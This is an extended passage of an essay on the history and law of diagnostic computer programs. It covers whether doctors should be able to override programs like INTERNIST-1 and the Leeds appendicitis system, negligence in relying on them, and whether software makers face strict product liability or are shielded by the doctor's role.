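A hypothetical case illustrates the 1985 article's worry about communication. A form asks whether the pain has moved, and the doctor ticks yes because the young woman's pain comes and goes in different places. In the records behind the program, however, doctors ticked yes only when pain had shifted from the navel to the lower right side, a typical sign of appendicitis. The program therefore calculates with the wrong finding, whereas a human colleague might have asked what the doctor meant.

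Doctors could also misread a program's output. INTERNIST-1 required a 90-point lead before it reported a diagnosis, and a hurried doctor could easily mistake the points for a percentage.

Designers in the late 1970s wanted programs to answer doctors' questions and justify their conclusions. A simpler option was for medical experts to test and approve a program, which would then give advice without explaining its reasons. The designers thought this less desirable because they were relying on physicians to tell reasonable suggestions from unreasonable ones.

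This is the weakest of the four arguments that the doctor should decide. A misunderstanding can do harm whoever makes the decision, and giving the doctor the final say helps only if the doctor notices the misunderstanding. Better engineering can also prevent some misunderstandings. PUFF, for example, asked the doctor no questions, so there were none to misread.

### Somebody to answer for the decision

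Goodman and colleagues argued that programs should remain subordinate to clinicians because clinicians understand the patient better and, unlike algorithms, are licensed by the state and accredited by specialty boards. A patient can demand an explanation from a doctor, complain to the licensing board and sue. Even if a program were right 99 times in 100, the patient it misdiagnosed would want someone to answer for the mistake.

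This argument depends on institutions that people could change. The philosopher Snapper proposed spreading responsibility more widely, and even assigning some duties to computers themselves, arguing that society would gain from broader use of machines in medical decisions. It is hard to see what an injured patient would gain from holding a computer responsible. Spreading responsibility is more plausible, since a hospital that installs a program and a company that sells it can both pay damages. The person who answers for a decision need not be the bedside doctor or a better diagnostician than the program.

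Holding doctors responsible can also distort their judgment. Vallbona described a project at Massachusetts General Hospital in which the computer warned physicians who prescribed an excessive dose. The physician had to adjust the dose or record a decision to overrule the warning before the hospital would dispense the drug. If the patient then came to harm, the record might incriminate the doctor. Vallbona feared that an "I-told-you-so" computer would discourage doctors from taking bold action when a particular patient needed it.

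Vallbona's solution was to treat the computer's warning like one in a textbook. Other physicians had supplied the data behind it, patients differ in how they use and excrete a drug, and the limits needed frequent revision. This is sensible advice about how much weight to give a warning, but it does not remove the pressure on a doctor who knows that the computer has recorded the disagreement.

### The case for diagnosis without doctors

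By 1990 the opinion that programs could help human diagnosticians but not replace them was common enough to be called the "standard view". James Mazoué attacked it that year, pointing out that human diagnosis is prone to many kinds of error. He also held that collecting a patient's data and working out the diagnosis are independent tasks, so a person could do the first and a machine the second. Recent progress encouraged him to reverse the usual phrase and propose "human-assisted computer diagnosis".

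The Leeds results of 1971 are about the best evidence available for this division of labour. Registrars examined the patients and the computer made the diagnoses. Surgeons would have avoided most of the needless operations if they had followed the computer's conclusions. Patients presumably cared more about avoiding a needless operation than about who made the diagnosis.

A simple calculation also counts against giving the doctor the final say. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor 80. They agree on 80 patients and are both right in 76 of those cases. In the 20 cases where they disagree, the program is right in 14, the doctor in 4, and neither in 2.

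| What happens when they disagree | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The program always prevails | 76 + 14 = 90 |
| The doctor always prevails | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| The doctor overrides only when right | 76 + 14 + 4 = 94 |

If the program diagnoses more accurately than the doctor, a doctor who overrides it at every disagreement loses the benefit of its greater accuracy, while one who overrides only its four mistakes does better than either could alone. The power to override is therefore useful only to a doctor who can tell when the program is wrong. Later experiments with electrocardiograms suggest that this is difficult, because readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

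Randolph Miller replied in the same year that diagnosis involves more than attaching the name of a disease to a list of findings. He argued that it is a process, and that carrying it out efficiently and ethically takes a broad knowledge of people as well as diseases. He also thought that the programs of the day were not nearly good enough to justify Mazoué's optimism.

Miller's point about process bears on the claim that the two tasks are independent, because what a doctor asks next depends on what the doctor already suspects. A good diagnostician who hears about the young woman's pain will ask about her last period because an ovarian cyst or a pregnancy outside the womb might explain it. At Leeds a fixed form could replace this kind of questioning because someone had already decided that the patient belonged in a study of sudden abdominal pain. In general medicine nobody makes that decision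 in advance. But INTERNIST-1 also chose its later questions based on the remaining candidate diseases, so linking the two tasks did not in principle require a human.

In general medicine, the evidence available in 1990 favored Miller's argument. INTERNIST-1 had been less accurate than the treating doctors on its test cases, and the commercial programs that Berner and colleagues tested in 1994 still missed many diagnoses. Mazoué's proposal deserved a trial for narrow complaints with good records and a careful examination.

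Miller's other claim, about knowing people, concerns the care around a diagnosis more than the diagnosis itself. Goodman and colleagues developed it in their textbook, where they wrote that it is not enough to tell patients they have cancer or HIV and hand over a prescription. A clinician also has to explain what the illness means in terms the patient can follow, and give comfort where needed. They noted that many jurisdictions have required counselling before and after an HIV test for this reason. These are good reasons for a patient to have a doctor, but they do not show that the doctor's opinion about appendicitis should take precedence over a more accurate one.

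### From opinion to principle

By 2014 the standard view was textbook doctrine. Goodman and colleagues ended their chapter with seven principles, the first of which was that software "should not be allowed to overrule a human decision". The others included proper training for users, careful evaluation of the tools, and ethical obligations for developers as well as clinicians.

They justified the first principle, that software should not overrule trained people, by writing that such people "remain, so far, best able to provide health care" for others. The words "so far" make the rule depend on a comparison whose result could change. Elsewhere in the chapter, they conceded that people might not always be better than software and that claims of human superiority need continual testing. For "the time being", they wrote, nobody should use a diagnostic program where a knowledgeable clinician could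 not immediately override faulty advice.

The principle also does not excuse a doctor who fails to use good software. Goodman and colleagues thought doctors were obliged to use a computer where the evidence showed that it improved care at an acceptable cost, as they believed it did for storing and retrieving laboratory results. Doctors also had to keep up with such evidence and learn what the system could and could not do.

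The demand for evaluation also had a long history. By 1979 researchers had proposed a series of tests loosely modelled on drug testing. Developers would first try a program on typical cases, then use a second program to search it for inconsistencies. Next they would compare its answers with those of unaided doctors, first on old records and then on new patients, with experienced clinicians reading every suggestion to catch gross errors. A controlled trial would follow, and finally a study of whether patients fared any better. Each new version would also have to get right every case that an earlier version had. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 were tested only on records and written cases before they were overtaken.

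The way success is measured can also bias the results toward the standard view. On that view, a program succeeds if clinicians perform better with it than without it. This is a reasonable test of an adviser, but it leaves out the comparison that mattered to Mazoué, between the assisted clinician and the program alone. In the trial of GPT-4 on written cases, the model barely raised physicians' scores, so by the standard test it achieved almost nothing. Yet the model working alone did far better than the physicians.

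Legislators have since written a version of the advisory role into law. The 21st Century Cures Act, which the US Congress passed in 2016, exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017), is that the maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not to rely primarily on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* similarly demanded that programs explain their recommendations. Australia's regulator adopted a similar exemption in 2021. According to *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, it covers certain software that the manufacturer does not intend to "replace the clinical judgement of a health professional".

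Both rules depend on the product's purpose. A maker can satisfy them by displaying the product's reasons, even if the doctor has no time to read them. The details are still changing. On January 29, the US Food and Drug Administration issued *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on such products, to replace a version that was 23 days old.

### How wide was the agreement?

People with otherwise different concerns agreed that programs should only advise. Vallbona, a physician, held this view in the 1960s, and the builders of QMR came to it after their experience with INTERNIST-1. In the eight-hospital trial, Adams and colleagues worried that doctors might lose the ability to decide for themselves, which implies that they thought doctors should go on deciding.

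Randolph Miller, however, wrote or co-wrote much of the written record. He helped to build INTERNIST-1, replied to Mazoué, and co-wrote the 1985 article, the paper on the Greek oracle and the 2014 textbook chapter. He also co-wrote *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997) for a consortium that included associations of nurses, medical librarians and informatics specialists. The consortium shows that concern about unsafe software had spread well beyond a few laboratories, but it is weaker evidence that the nurses and librarians had considered who should prevail when a doctor and a program disagree.

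Doctors and program makers who agreed that programs should only advise also had something to gain. Doctors kept their authority, and makers could hope that a doctor who made the decision would also take the blame. The view may still be right, but these interests are a reason to examine the arguments for it and not just count the people who accepted it.

Most of the arguments depended on the programs' weaknesses. Doctors would have to correct programs less if they had wider knowledge, better ways of entering findings and clear explanations, as the textbook's "so far" implies. The need for somebody to answer to the patient would last longer. Even if a program almost never missed appendicitis, someone would have to examine the young woman, explain why she needed an operation, obtain her consent and face her if the diagnosis was wrong. But that person could do all of this while following the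 program's advice nearly every time.

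## Was a doctor negligent for following a wrong computer diagnosis?

A doctor who nearly always followed a program's advice would eventually follow wrong advice. Most of the lawyers who considered that situation in the 1980s largely agreed that the program's error did not excuse the doctor, who had examined the patient and made the decision. They also thought that following the program was not negligent in itself, because careful doctors also reach wrong diagnoses. The patient would have to prove that the doctor had trusted the program more than a careful doctor would have.

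### The reasonable reliance test

This answer is usually stated as Vincent Brannigan, a lawyer, and Ruth Dayhoff, a physician, put it in *Liability for Personal Injuries Caused by Defective Medical Computer Programs* (1981). They tried to work out what a court would decide if a faulty program led to a patient's injury. In the passage that Mortimer quotes, they held that the law can normally require no more of a physician than "reasonable reliance on the functioning of a program". A physician who relies on it unreasonably is liable for negligence. A court would decide whether the reliance was reasonable by comparing the physician with other physicians in similar circumstances, as in any malpractice case.

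A patient could try to avoid having to prove negligence by treating the doctor as the supplier of a defective program. Under strict product liability, a maker or seller pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Courts had mostly rejected that argument for other tools. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), the New Jersey case of the broken needle, the court found that the dentist was no better able than the patient to discover the flaw, and that the patient had come for the dentist's skill, not for the needle. In *Barbee v. Rogers* (1968), the patient complained that the optometrists had fitted his contact lenses badly but did not prove that the lenses were flawed, and the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability to a professional service. Mortimer concluded that a claim against a doctor for misusing an expert system should also rest on negligence.

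*Magrine* would reassure a doctor whose program contained a programming error, since few doctors could find one. But Brannigan and Dayhoff cite another New Jersey case, *Anderson v. Somberg* (1975), to show that a hospital or doctor may have to prove that they were not negligent. If a court extended that rule to diagnostic programs, the change would greatly help a patient who could not tell whether the doctor or the program had failed.

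### Charts and laboratory reports

Mortimer took the comparison with navigational charts from Brannigan and Dayhoff, who pointed out that charts, like medical programs, turn raw data into a more usable form. A pilot cannot survey the mountains before landing and may trust the heights printed on the chart, but must still judge whether the approach is safe in the current weather and with that aircraft.

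Mortimer applied the comparison to a program that flags abnormal test results. The doctor may rely on the flag, but if a patient has an unusual susceptibility that the program would not flag, the doctor has to supply that knowledge. For example, a blood pressure that is normal for most people may be dangerously low for someone whose pressure is usually high, and a program without that patient's usual reading will not flag it.

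The comparison suits flags better than diagnoses. The numbers in INTERNIST-1's disease profiles were experts' judgments, so trusting its data meant trusting those judgments. The program was working as designed when it concluded that a patient with pancreatitis had liver cancer. A doctor who accepted that conclusion could claim to have relied only on the program's functioning. The patient's lawyer would reply that the doctor had accepted an opinion, and would have the better argument, because Brannigan and Dayhoff also expected physicians to use their support materials "in a critical way".

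Accurate information can mislead if it is presented badly. Brannigan and Dayhoff discussed a 1981 federal appeals decision about a chart published by Jeppesen, a maker of charts for pilots. The court found the chart unsafe for its intended use because its graphics gave a false impression, although the information on it was correct. The suit was against the chart's maker, but a printout can mislead a doctor in the same way. A list that ranks harmless pain first and appendicitis second may give the probabilities accurately and still leave a tired doctor with the impression that the patient does not have appendicitis.

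John Norris and David Szabo, two Boston health lawyers, introduced Brannigan and Dayhoff's article to readers of the *American Journal of Law & Medicine*. In *Removing Some Impediments to Development of America's Third- and Fourth-Generation Health Care* (1981), they thought that a physician who "negligently relies on an improper computer diagnosis" would probably be liable directly to the patient. They preferred to compare computer diagnoses with laboratory tests. They expected that physicians in most states would still have to rely mainly on their own medical judgment, as they did when interpreting test results, whether or not a machine had run the test.

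A computer diagnosis can be compared to a blood count. A doctor decides what the count means for the particular patient and repeats the test only if the result does not fit. A normal white cell count, for instance, does not rule out appendicitis in someone with a rigid abdomen. Doctors can rely on laboratory tests because laboratories check their machines against samples of known value, and because doctors learn roughly how often a given test misleads. The comparison suggests that a doctor may start to trust a program once it has a similar record. Few diagnostic programs had one, and the Leeds program had proved much less accurate in other hospitals.

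Norris and Szabo argued that a hospital could also be negligent in selecting, installing, operating or maintaining a system, or in deciding when staff should use it. A nurse who acted on a computer's diagnosis without a physician would be more exposed to liability than one who acted on a physician's diagnosis, because the law "needs a person to whom liability can be attached". That would have been a problem for the corpsmen on US Navy submarines, but Norris and Szabo thought it unlikely that anyone would soon trust a computer to diagnose without a physician.

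### Blaming the program

Frank (1988), in *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two*, made a harsher argument to people who built such programs. The law lets only licensed doctors practise medicine, and Frank expected the profession to use that rule to keep programs as aids. He argued that a doctor who treats a patient wrongly and then blames the program admits to having let the computer perform as a doctor. In Frank's view, a profession that reserves its work for its own members must accept "complete responsibility for professional misjudgment".

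This leaves the doctor with two poor defences. One is to claim the decision as his or her own, which means justifying it without relying on the printout. The other is to say that the program made the decision, but letting it do so may look worse than making a wrong diagnosis.

The argument is flawed because it would also condemn much of ordinary medicine. A surgeon may remove a breast because a pathologist has reported cancer, without having examined the slide and perhaps without being able to interpret it. If the report was wrong but nothing about the patient cast doubt on it, few experts would call the surgeon careless, and nobody would accuse the surgeon of letting the pathologist perform the operation. Doctors already relied on computers in this way. Mortimer counted the programs in CT scanners among those that medical staff used routinely without questioning their accuracy, and no human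 could have done the scanner's calculations by hand.

Frank could answer that a pathologist is a licensed doctor who can be sued over the report, whereas no licensed person is responsible for a diagnostic program's output. PUFF was an exception because a lung specialist checked and signed each report, so a doctor who relied on one was relying on the specialist. Frank's answer would explain why a doctor who blames a program cannot pass the blame to a colleague, but it would not show that consulting or believing the program was careless.

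In discussing whether a wrong diagnosis would prove that a program was defective, Frank conceded that courts do not judge human physicians so harshly, since their diagnoses need only be "reasonable". If so, complete responsibility for misjudgment cannot mean responsibility for every wrong answer. A doctor who followed a wrong diagnosis after giving the program's advice about as much weight as it deserved made a mistake, but was not negligent. Frank's argument defeats the defence that the computer made the decision, but not the defence that the program's answer was one good reason among several.

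The rules of evidence pushed doctors in the same direction. As Frank explained, American courts generally excluded hearsay, a statement offered to prove that its content is true when its source cannot be cross-examined in court. A computer could not be cross-examined, so a printout was presumptively inadmissible as proof that the patient's pain was harmless. But a party could use computer output to prove that somebody had used a computer. By the same reasoning, a doctor could probably show the jury a printout to explain what he or she had read before deciding. The printout would then count as part of the doctor's reasons, and the jury would still have to decide whether those reasons were good.

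### What made reliance unreasonable

No court had listed unreasonable ways to rely on a program, but the test and the programs' known faults suggest several.

The plainest form of negligence was trusting a program that nobody had properly tested. The builders of INTERNIST-1 had judged it not yet reliable enough for the clinic, and a doctor who followed it anyway would have had to justify ignoring their judgment. A doctor cannot make up for missing tests by watching how a program performs. Sánchez describes a modern example, a commercial program for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw its alerts one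 patient at a time could not tell how bad it was.

A doctor could be negligent in choosing a program, even before using it on a patient. Mortimer suggested that a jury might find a physician negligent for buying a new expert system without first checking how the medical community had reacted to it. Because the systems were so new, Mortimer also wondered whether courts should treat buying one like trying a new operation or cancer treatment.

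The first suggestion fits a standard of care based on custom, since expert witnesses would testify to what the profession thought of the system. But few doctors had used such a system, so their opinions were poor evidence of its accuracy. A doctor would have learned more from a published trial than from asking colleagues. Norris and Szabo's point about hospitals matters more for a doctor on night duty, who had usually not chosen the computer, although even that doctor ought to have known what the program was for.

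That knowledge would also keep a doctor from using a program outside its field. MYCIN covered only infections. The Leeds program selected from seven causes of sudden abdominal pain, and it would have selected from the same seven for a patient whose pain had lasted for months. Such a program gives a plausible answer even to a question it wasn't built to handle, and the printout contains no warning of this.

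If a doctor entered the findings carelessly, the error was the doctor's own, even if it later looked like the computer's. A doctor who ticked the wrong box, or let an assistant guess at an answer, could hardly claim to have relied reasonably on the resulting diagnosis.

The most difficult cases involve findings that could not be entered into the program. A patient who takes steroids may have little tenderness even when the appendix is badly inflamed. If the form has no question about steroids, the program will treat the missing tenderness as evidence against appendicitis, and only the doctor can correct for that. This is another example of Mortimer's unflagged susceptibility. Brannigan and Dayhoff's demand for independent judgment is hardest to meet in such cases, but it is fair because the doctor has information that the program lacks.

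### The young woman sent home

These points would apply together in the case of the twenty-year-old with abdominal pain. Her doctor suspects appendicitis, but the program ranks harmless pain first. The doctor sends her home, and her appendix bursts that night.

Her lawyer would begin with the form the doctor filled in. In the invented figures used earlier, one kind of tenderness raised the odds of appendicitis against harmless pain to 2:1. Suppose she has this tenderness, but it is slight, and the doctor hurriedly records it as absent. Among patients without it, 5 have appendicitis for every 40 with harmless pain, so the program gives odds of 1:8. The doctor's error has lowered the odds by a factor of 16, although the program calculated correctly.

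Odds of 1:8 do not rule out appendicitis either. If those were the only two possible diagnoses, one such patient in nine would have it. A burst appendix is dangerous, and the doctor could have kept her in hospital overnight and examined her again in the morning at little cost. A doctor who saw harmless pain at the top of the list and looked no further has trusted the data without judging what it means. On these facts the patient would have a strong case, even if the program were excellent.

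Suppose instead that the doctor examined her carefully and entered every finding correctly, that the hospital had tested the program on its own patients, and that the doctor told her to come back if the pain grew worse. The program was wrong because her illness was unusual. If experts testified that many careful doctors would have sent her home on those findings, she would probably lose her case, and the printout would hardly matter. If they testified that most would have kept her in the hospital, the doctor would have to argue that the printout justified sending her home. Few American experts in 1985 had enough experience with such programs to support that argument. In England, many more doctors had used the Leeds program, so a defendant there had a better chance of finding the responsible body of opinion that *Bolam* required.

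The doctor's first suspicion of appendicitis would damage the defence, because it shows that a doctor could see the signs that evening. It also helps the patient prove causation, because without the program the doctor would probably have kept her in hospital.

The defence might reply that most competent doctors would also have followed the computer. There is now some evidence for this. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 sets of images with and without prompts from an AI system. For cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the system and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors. But if ordinary careful doctors tend to miss what a program misses, a standard based on what ordinary doctors do will excuse many of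 them. A patient's lawyer would say that a doctor who knows of this tendency should reach a diagnosis before looking at the computer's.

### English claims in 2026

The 1980s answer still holds, and in England it still rests on very little case law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that sets out how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for harm from AI. According to a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the *Bolam* test still applies. NHS trusts that use AI also have a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust remains answerable to the patient even if it hands the work to somebody else.

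On September 10, 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, published guidance to accompany a national commission's report on regulating AI in healthcare. It named *Bolam* as the governing test, along with *Bolitho*, a 1997 decision that allows a judge to reject a body of medical opinion that has no logical basis. It added that case law had not yet clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI. NHS Resolution also said that clinicians should always check an AI result before acting on it, "as with any other test or result", a comparison Norris and Szabo had made 45 years earlier.

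NHS Resolution expected lawyers to argue over whether the clinician had relied on the AI appropriately or had failed to use their own judgment. Lawyers might also ask whether the clinician had followed guidance, training and the terms of the product's approval, and whether anyone had disregarded its known limitations. Most of these arguments could have been drawn from what Brannigan and Dayhoff wrote in 1981.

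In practice, an English doctor's position is easier than these questions suggest. NHS Resolution considers claims far more likely against the NHS organisation than against the developer, and its schemes cover employees who use AI to treat NHS patients in the course of their work, even without approval. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. However, eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned that doctors could face negligence claims over AI tools' mistakes unless the government updated the liability rules. The society was concerned that clinicians and the health service might be held responsible for systems they had not built, which is close to what Frank thought doctors had to accept.

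Sánchez wrote in October 2026 that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which the use of AI in a patient's care was a possible factor. Sánchez added that the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, had received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. Both statements come from an opinion article on professional ethics that Sokol published in September. The claims are allegations, and NHS Resolution may settle them without a court deciding whether a doctor relied on AI unreasonably. They may not concern diagnosis, since the NHS also uses AI to summarise consultations and draft letters to patients.

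Sokol advised doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system had produced it, and to write that reason down. The young woman's doctor would have had to record which examination findings made harmless pain more likely than appendicitis, and might have noticed while writing that the examination gave little support for that conclusion.

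## Did the doctor's role shield the makers of programs from liability?

A patient harmed by a wrong computer diagnosis could sue the program's maker as well as the doctor. In *Expert System Liability*, a December message to an online forum on AI, Cole (1987) predicted that the patient's lawyer would sue everybody involved because the law was unclear about who was liable.

Because a doctor had stood between the program and the patient, the maker could defend itself in two ways. It could argue that it owed its warnings to the doctor and had given them, or that the doctor's own decision had caused the injury, regardless of any fault in the program. Later writers often treated these as one defence, but they protect the maker in different circumstances.

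### A rule made for prescription drugs

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who will use its product, but under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug may warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (Girod, 2007) explains that a maker who properly warns the doctor is immune from a claim that it failed to warn. A federal appeals court gave the doctrine its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a drug that had damaged a woman's eyesight. Patients cannot buy such drugs without a prescription, and the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk against the benefit. The doctor has a separate duty to tell the patient about the risk.

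The doctrine protects only a maker whose warning was adequate. It assumes a case like *Reed v. Church*, in which the manufacturer's pamphlets warned of blindness and the Virginia doctor who had them was at fault for not acting on them. It also applies only to claims that the maker failed to warn, so a maker whose factory contaminates a batch of pills is still liable, whatever the leaflet says. The doctrine did not exempt drug makers from product liability altogether. In *Feldman v. Lederle* (1984), they argued that strict product liability should not apply to prescription drugs, and New Jersey's Supreme Court disagreed.

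Under the doctrine, a software maker would owe patients no warning of its own if it told doctors which diseases the program covered, how often it was wrong and which patients it was likely to misdiagnose. The doctor would examine the patient and decide how much to rely on the program's answer. Suppose the maker of a Leeds-type program had told hospitals that the program could not diagnose a bleeding ovarian cyst, and a doctor used it on a woman who had one. She could not complain that the maker had failed to warn her as well.

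The doctrine suits software in some ways, since the patient never sees the program and could do nothing with a warning on its screen. But a drug acts on the body whatever the doctor thinks of it, while a diagnostic program can usually harm a patient only by influencing the doctor. The warning therefore goes to the same person the program misleads, and it is less likely to work on a tired doctor who has just read a plausible list of diagnoses.

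### Who used the doctrine in the 1980s

Very few writers applied the doctrine by name to diagnostic programs. Flannagan (1986), in *Products Liability*, discussed it as a rule about warnings for prescription drugs. Frank and Mortimer both argued that a doctor's judgment could protect a program's maker, but they based their arguments on causation and did not use the term.

In *How Is An Anesthesia Machine Like A Lawnmower?*, Richards and Walter (1989) thought makers of complex medical machinery were relying too much on the doctor's role to shield them from liability. Engineers assumed that only trained and competent people would operate an anaesthesia machine, as only trained pilots fly airplanes. Courts treated the machine more like a lawnmower, which anyone might use. Richards and Walter thought the courts were right, because makers had left it to the medical profession to judge users' skill,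 and doctors were using the machines without training.

Their argument applies easily to diagnostic programs. A doctor who knows a great deal about abdominal pain might know nothing about Bayes's theorem or the patients whose records supplied the program's probabilities. Such a doctor is learned in medicine but may not understand the product well enough to be a useful intermediary.

### Breaking the chain of causation

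A superseding cause is an act that comes between a defect and an injury and relieves the party responsible for the defect of liability. Frank wrote that when a professional takes a program's advice and then deals with the patient in person, human judgment will probably be a "sufficient superseding event" unless the computer somehow communicates directly with the patient.

Frank supported this with the licensing rules on who may practise medicine. The law counts something as a cause only if it contributes materially to the injury, and the licensing rules prohibit a program from contributing materially to treatment. Frank concluded that the rules that kept developers out of the consumer market also relieved them of much potential liability. But a program could contribute to treatment even though the rules prohibited it. If the doctor sent the young woman home because of the printout, the program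 contributed to her injury.

Frank's own account of causation also weakens the defence of superseding cause. Judges decide as a matter of policy how far back to trace an injury, and under the more generous tests they stop only at extremely unpredictable events. A doctor who follows a diagnostic program is doing what its maker sells it for. The defence is therefore stronger when a doctor uses a program in a way its maker did not intend, such as using the Leeds program on someone whose pain has lasted for months.

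Three versions of the young woman's case show how the two defences would probably differ.

| What went wrong | Duty to warn | Superseding cause |
|---|---|---|
| The maker told doctors that the program could not name an ovarian cyst, and the doctor overlooked one | The maker has met it | A good defence, since the doctor ignored a known limit |
| The maker knew of this limit and told nobody | The maker has breached it | A weak defence, since the maker expected doctors to trust the program |
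| A programming error gave appendicitis the score for harmless pain | A general warning does not excuse the error | Depends on whether a careful doctor would have noticed |

A maker who escaped the patient's suit might still face one from the doctor, who could try to recover the damages paid to the patient. Frank thought the doctor would have difficulty winning, because courts generally limited strict liability to physical injury and property damage. The doctor had lost only money and so would have to prove negligence, which would be difficult if the developer had tested the program carefully and stated its limitations. Frank expected courts to demand more care from the makers of "shallow" systems than from the makers of systems that reasoned from a sound causal model of the disease, because the causal systems should be more reliable.

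### The case for strict liability

Brannigan and Dayhoff predicted in 1981 that courts would treat medical programs as products and hold their makers strictly liable for defects that caused injury. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, a seller was liable if a product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold, and reached the user without substantial change. Sellers could not use the usual defences to negligence and warranty claims.

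This would have helped patients a great deal, because to prove negligence, according to Mortimer, a patient might have to find the specific mistake among thousands of pieces of information in a program and then show that carelessness had caused it. The maker knew far more about the program, could test it before sale, and could spread the cost of injuries over all buyers through the price. Brannigan and Dayhoff also warned hospitals that they could be liable as makers or distributors. A hospital that wrote its own program was in the same position as a company that assembles parts into a finished product.

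Two later decisions about flight charts supported their prediction. Levy and Bell (1990) described both in *Software Product Liability*. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), inaccurate charts had caused a fatal crash, and a federal appeals court held that the charts were products because the publisher mass-produced them and buyers relied on them without altering them. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), another appeals court held a publisher strictly liable for a faulty landing procedure, although the publisher had obtained the information from the government.

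These decisions show that professional judgment does not always protect the maker. The publishers were liable even though reading charts critically is part of a trained pilot's job. However, courts had refused to apply strict liability to the contents of books. In *Cardozo v. True* (Florida, 1977), an exotic ingredient in a cookbook recipe poisoned a woman, and the court held that the information in the book was not a product. A diagnostic program is like a chart because its user cannot easily redo the work behind it, but it is also like a book because it offers advice for the reader to adapt. When Levy and Bell wrote, few software cases had reached the courts, and none had settled which comparison was right.

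Opponents of strict liability feared that it would keep useful programs off the market. Mortimer described their argument that small firms would be unable to find or afford insurance, leaving the field to large companies that could cover their own losses. *Liability for medical expert systems* similarly suggests that legislators may want to restrict lawsuits to avoid discouraging people from building such systems.

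### When is a wrong answer a defect?

Even under strict liability, the patient would still have had to prove a defect, and lawyers distinguished two kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a typing error made while coding the design. A design defect is a fault in the design itself. To prove a design defect, the patient had to show that a better design was reasonably available, which Mortimer thought came close to proving negligence.

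Manufacturing defects could be hard to distinguish from design defects in a program like INTERNIST-1. In its profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice had an evoking strength of 1, which added 4 points. If a typist had entered a 4 by mistake, jaundice would have added 40 points, and the error would be a manufacturing defect. If the experts had chosen the 4 themselves after reading the literature, the patient would have to argue that their judgment was a design defect. The printout would be the same either way, and years later perhaps nobody could tell which had happened.

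Mortimer reports that Brannigan and Dayhoff suggested automatically treating any system used for patients as a finished production system, subject to strict liability, which would discourage makers from releasing programs too early. Mortimer objects that delay also harms patients if they need the program.

Many wrong diagnoses would occur without either kind of defect. In the earlier example, one patient in nine with the recorded findings had appendicitis, and even a perfectly built program would rank harmless pain first for that patient. The program would not be defective, because its estimate of the probability would be correct even though the less likely condition was present.

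### A product, or a tool within a service?

In 1989 Randolph Miller took the opposing view, that a diagnostic program was a tool doctors used while providing a service, so the negligence rules of malpractice should govern. He thought courts were more likely to see a program as the doctor's tool than as a product the patient owned, and expected strict liability to apply only in special circumstances. He also recognised that programs had features of both products and services, and that courts would have to decide case by case.

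Gill had made a similar argument in a 1986 law review comment, which Mortimer quotes at length. In Gill's view, one of the more persuasive reasons to call an expert system a service was that "these programs practice medicine". A patient might buy and use a program at home, but in a hospital only the doctor used it, and the product was "inseparable from the service transaction". Gill also pointed out that a defect in the program injures someone only when the doctor fails to notice the error and acts on the program's advice. A doctor who makes this mistake should be judged by the same negligence standard as one who makes a mistake working from memory.

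That last argument is a convincing defence of the doctor but a much weaker defence of the maker, because the maker can be selling a product to the doctor even while the doctor provides a service to the patient. Gill's remark about practising medicine is also awkward for makers to adopt, since the licensing rules Frank relied on exist to stop anyone but a doctor from practising it.

Levy and Bell described some of the ways judges had handled the same problem with business software, where they had to decide whether the law on sales of goods applied. In *Micro-Managers v. Gregory* (Wisconsin, 1988), labour and support made up $55,968 of the $59,828 a customer had paid for a custom program, so the court treated the deal as a contract for services. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), a federal court decided that a software package was a good even though the seller had also supplied training,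 repairs and upgrades.

Mortimer borrowed a comparison between programs and suits. A program written for one hospital is like a tailored suit. Its maker has only one customer and cannot spread the cost of an injury over many sales, so negligence is the fair rule. A program sold unchanged to many buyers is like a ready-made suit, and its maker should be strictly liable. If somebody alters a ready-made program to fit a buyer, Mortimer thought courts should have some discretion, because both a product and a service are involved.

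Mortimer's comparison of programs to tailored and ready-made suits is helpful, but her use of the third category, altered suits, is confused. She listed INTERNIST and MYCIN as ready-made, then classed expert systems used by doctors as altered because the doctor adds professional judgment. Judging a program's output does not alter the program. If it did, no program sold to doctors could be ready-made. A hospital that replaced the Leeds patients' records with those of its own patients would have altered the program, and might then share responsibility for wrong probabilities.

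### The dentist's needle

Mortimer and the other writers on doctors' tools relied on a decision by the Superior Court of New Jersey, *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967). In November 1963 a dentist was giving Frances Magrine a local anaesthetic when the needle separated from the syringe, leaving more than an inch and a half of it in her jaw. The dentist had used the needle about eight times over three weeks. It had a hidden flaw, and Magrine agreed that the dentist had not been careless. She still asked the court to hold him strictly liable, though she conceded that no court had ever held someone strictly liable for merely using a defective article.

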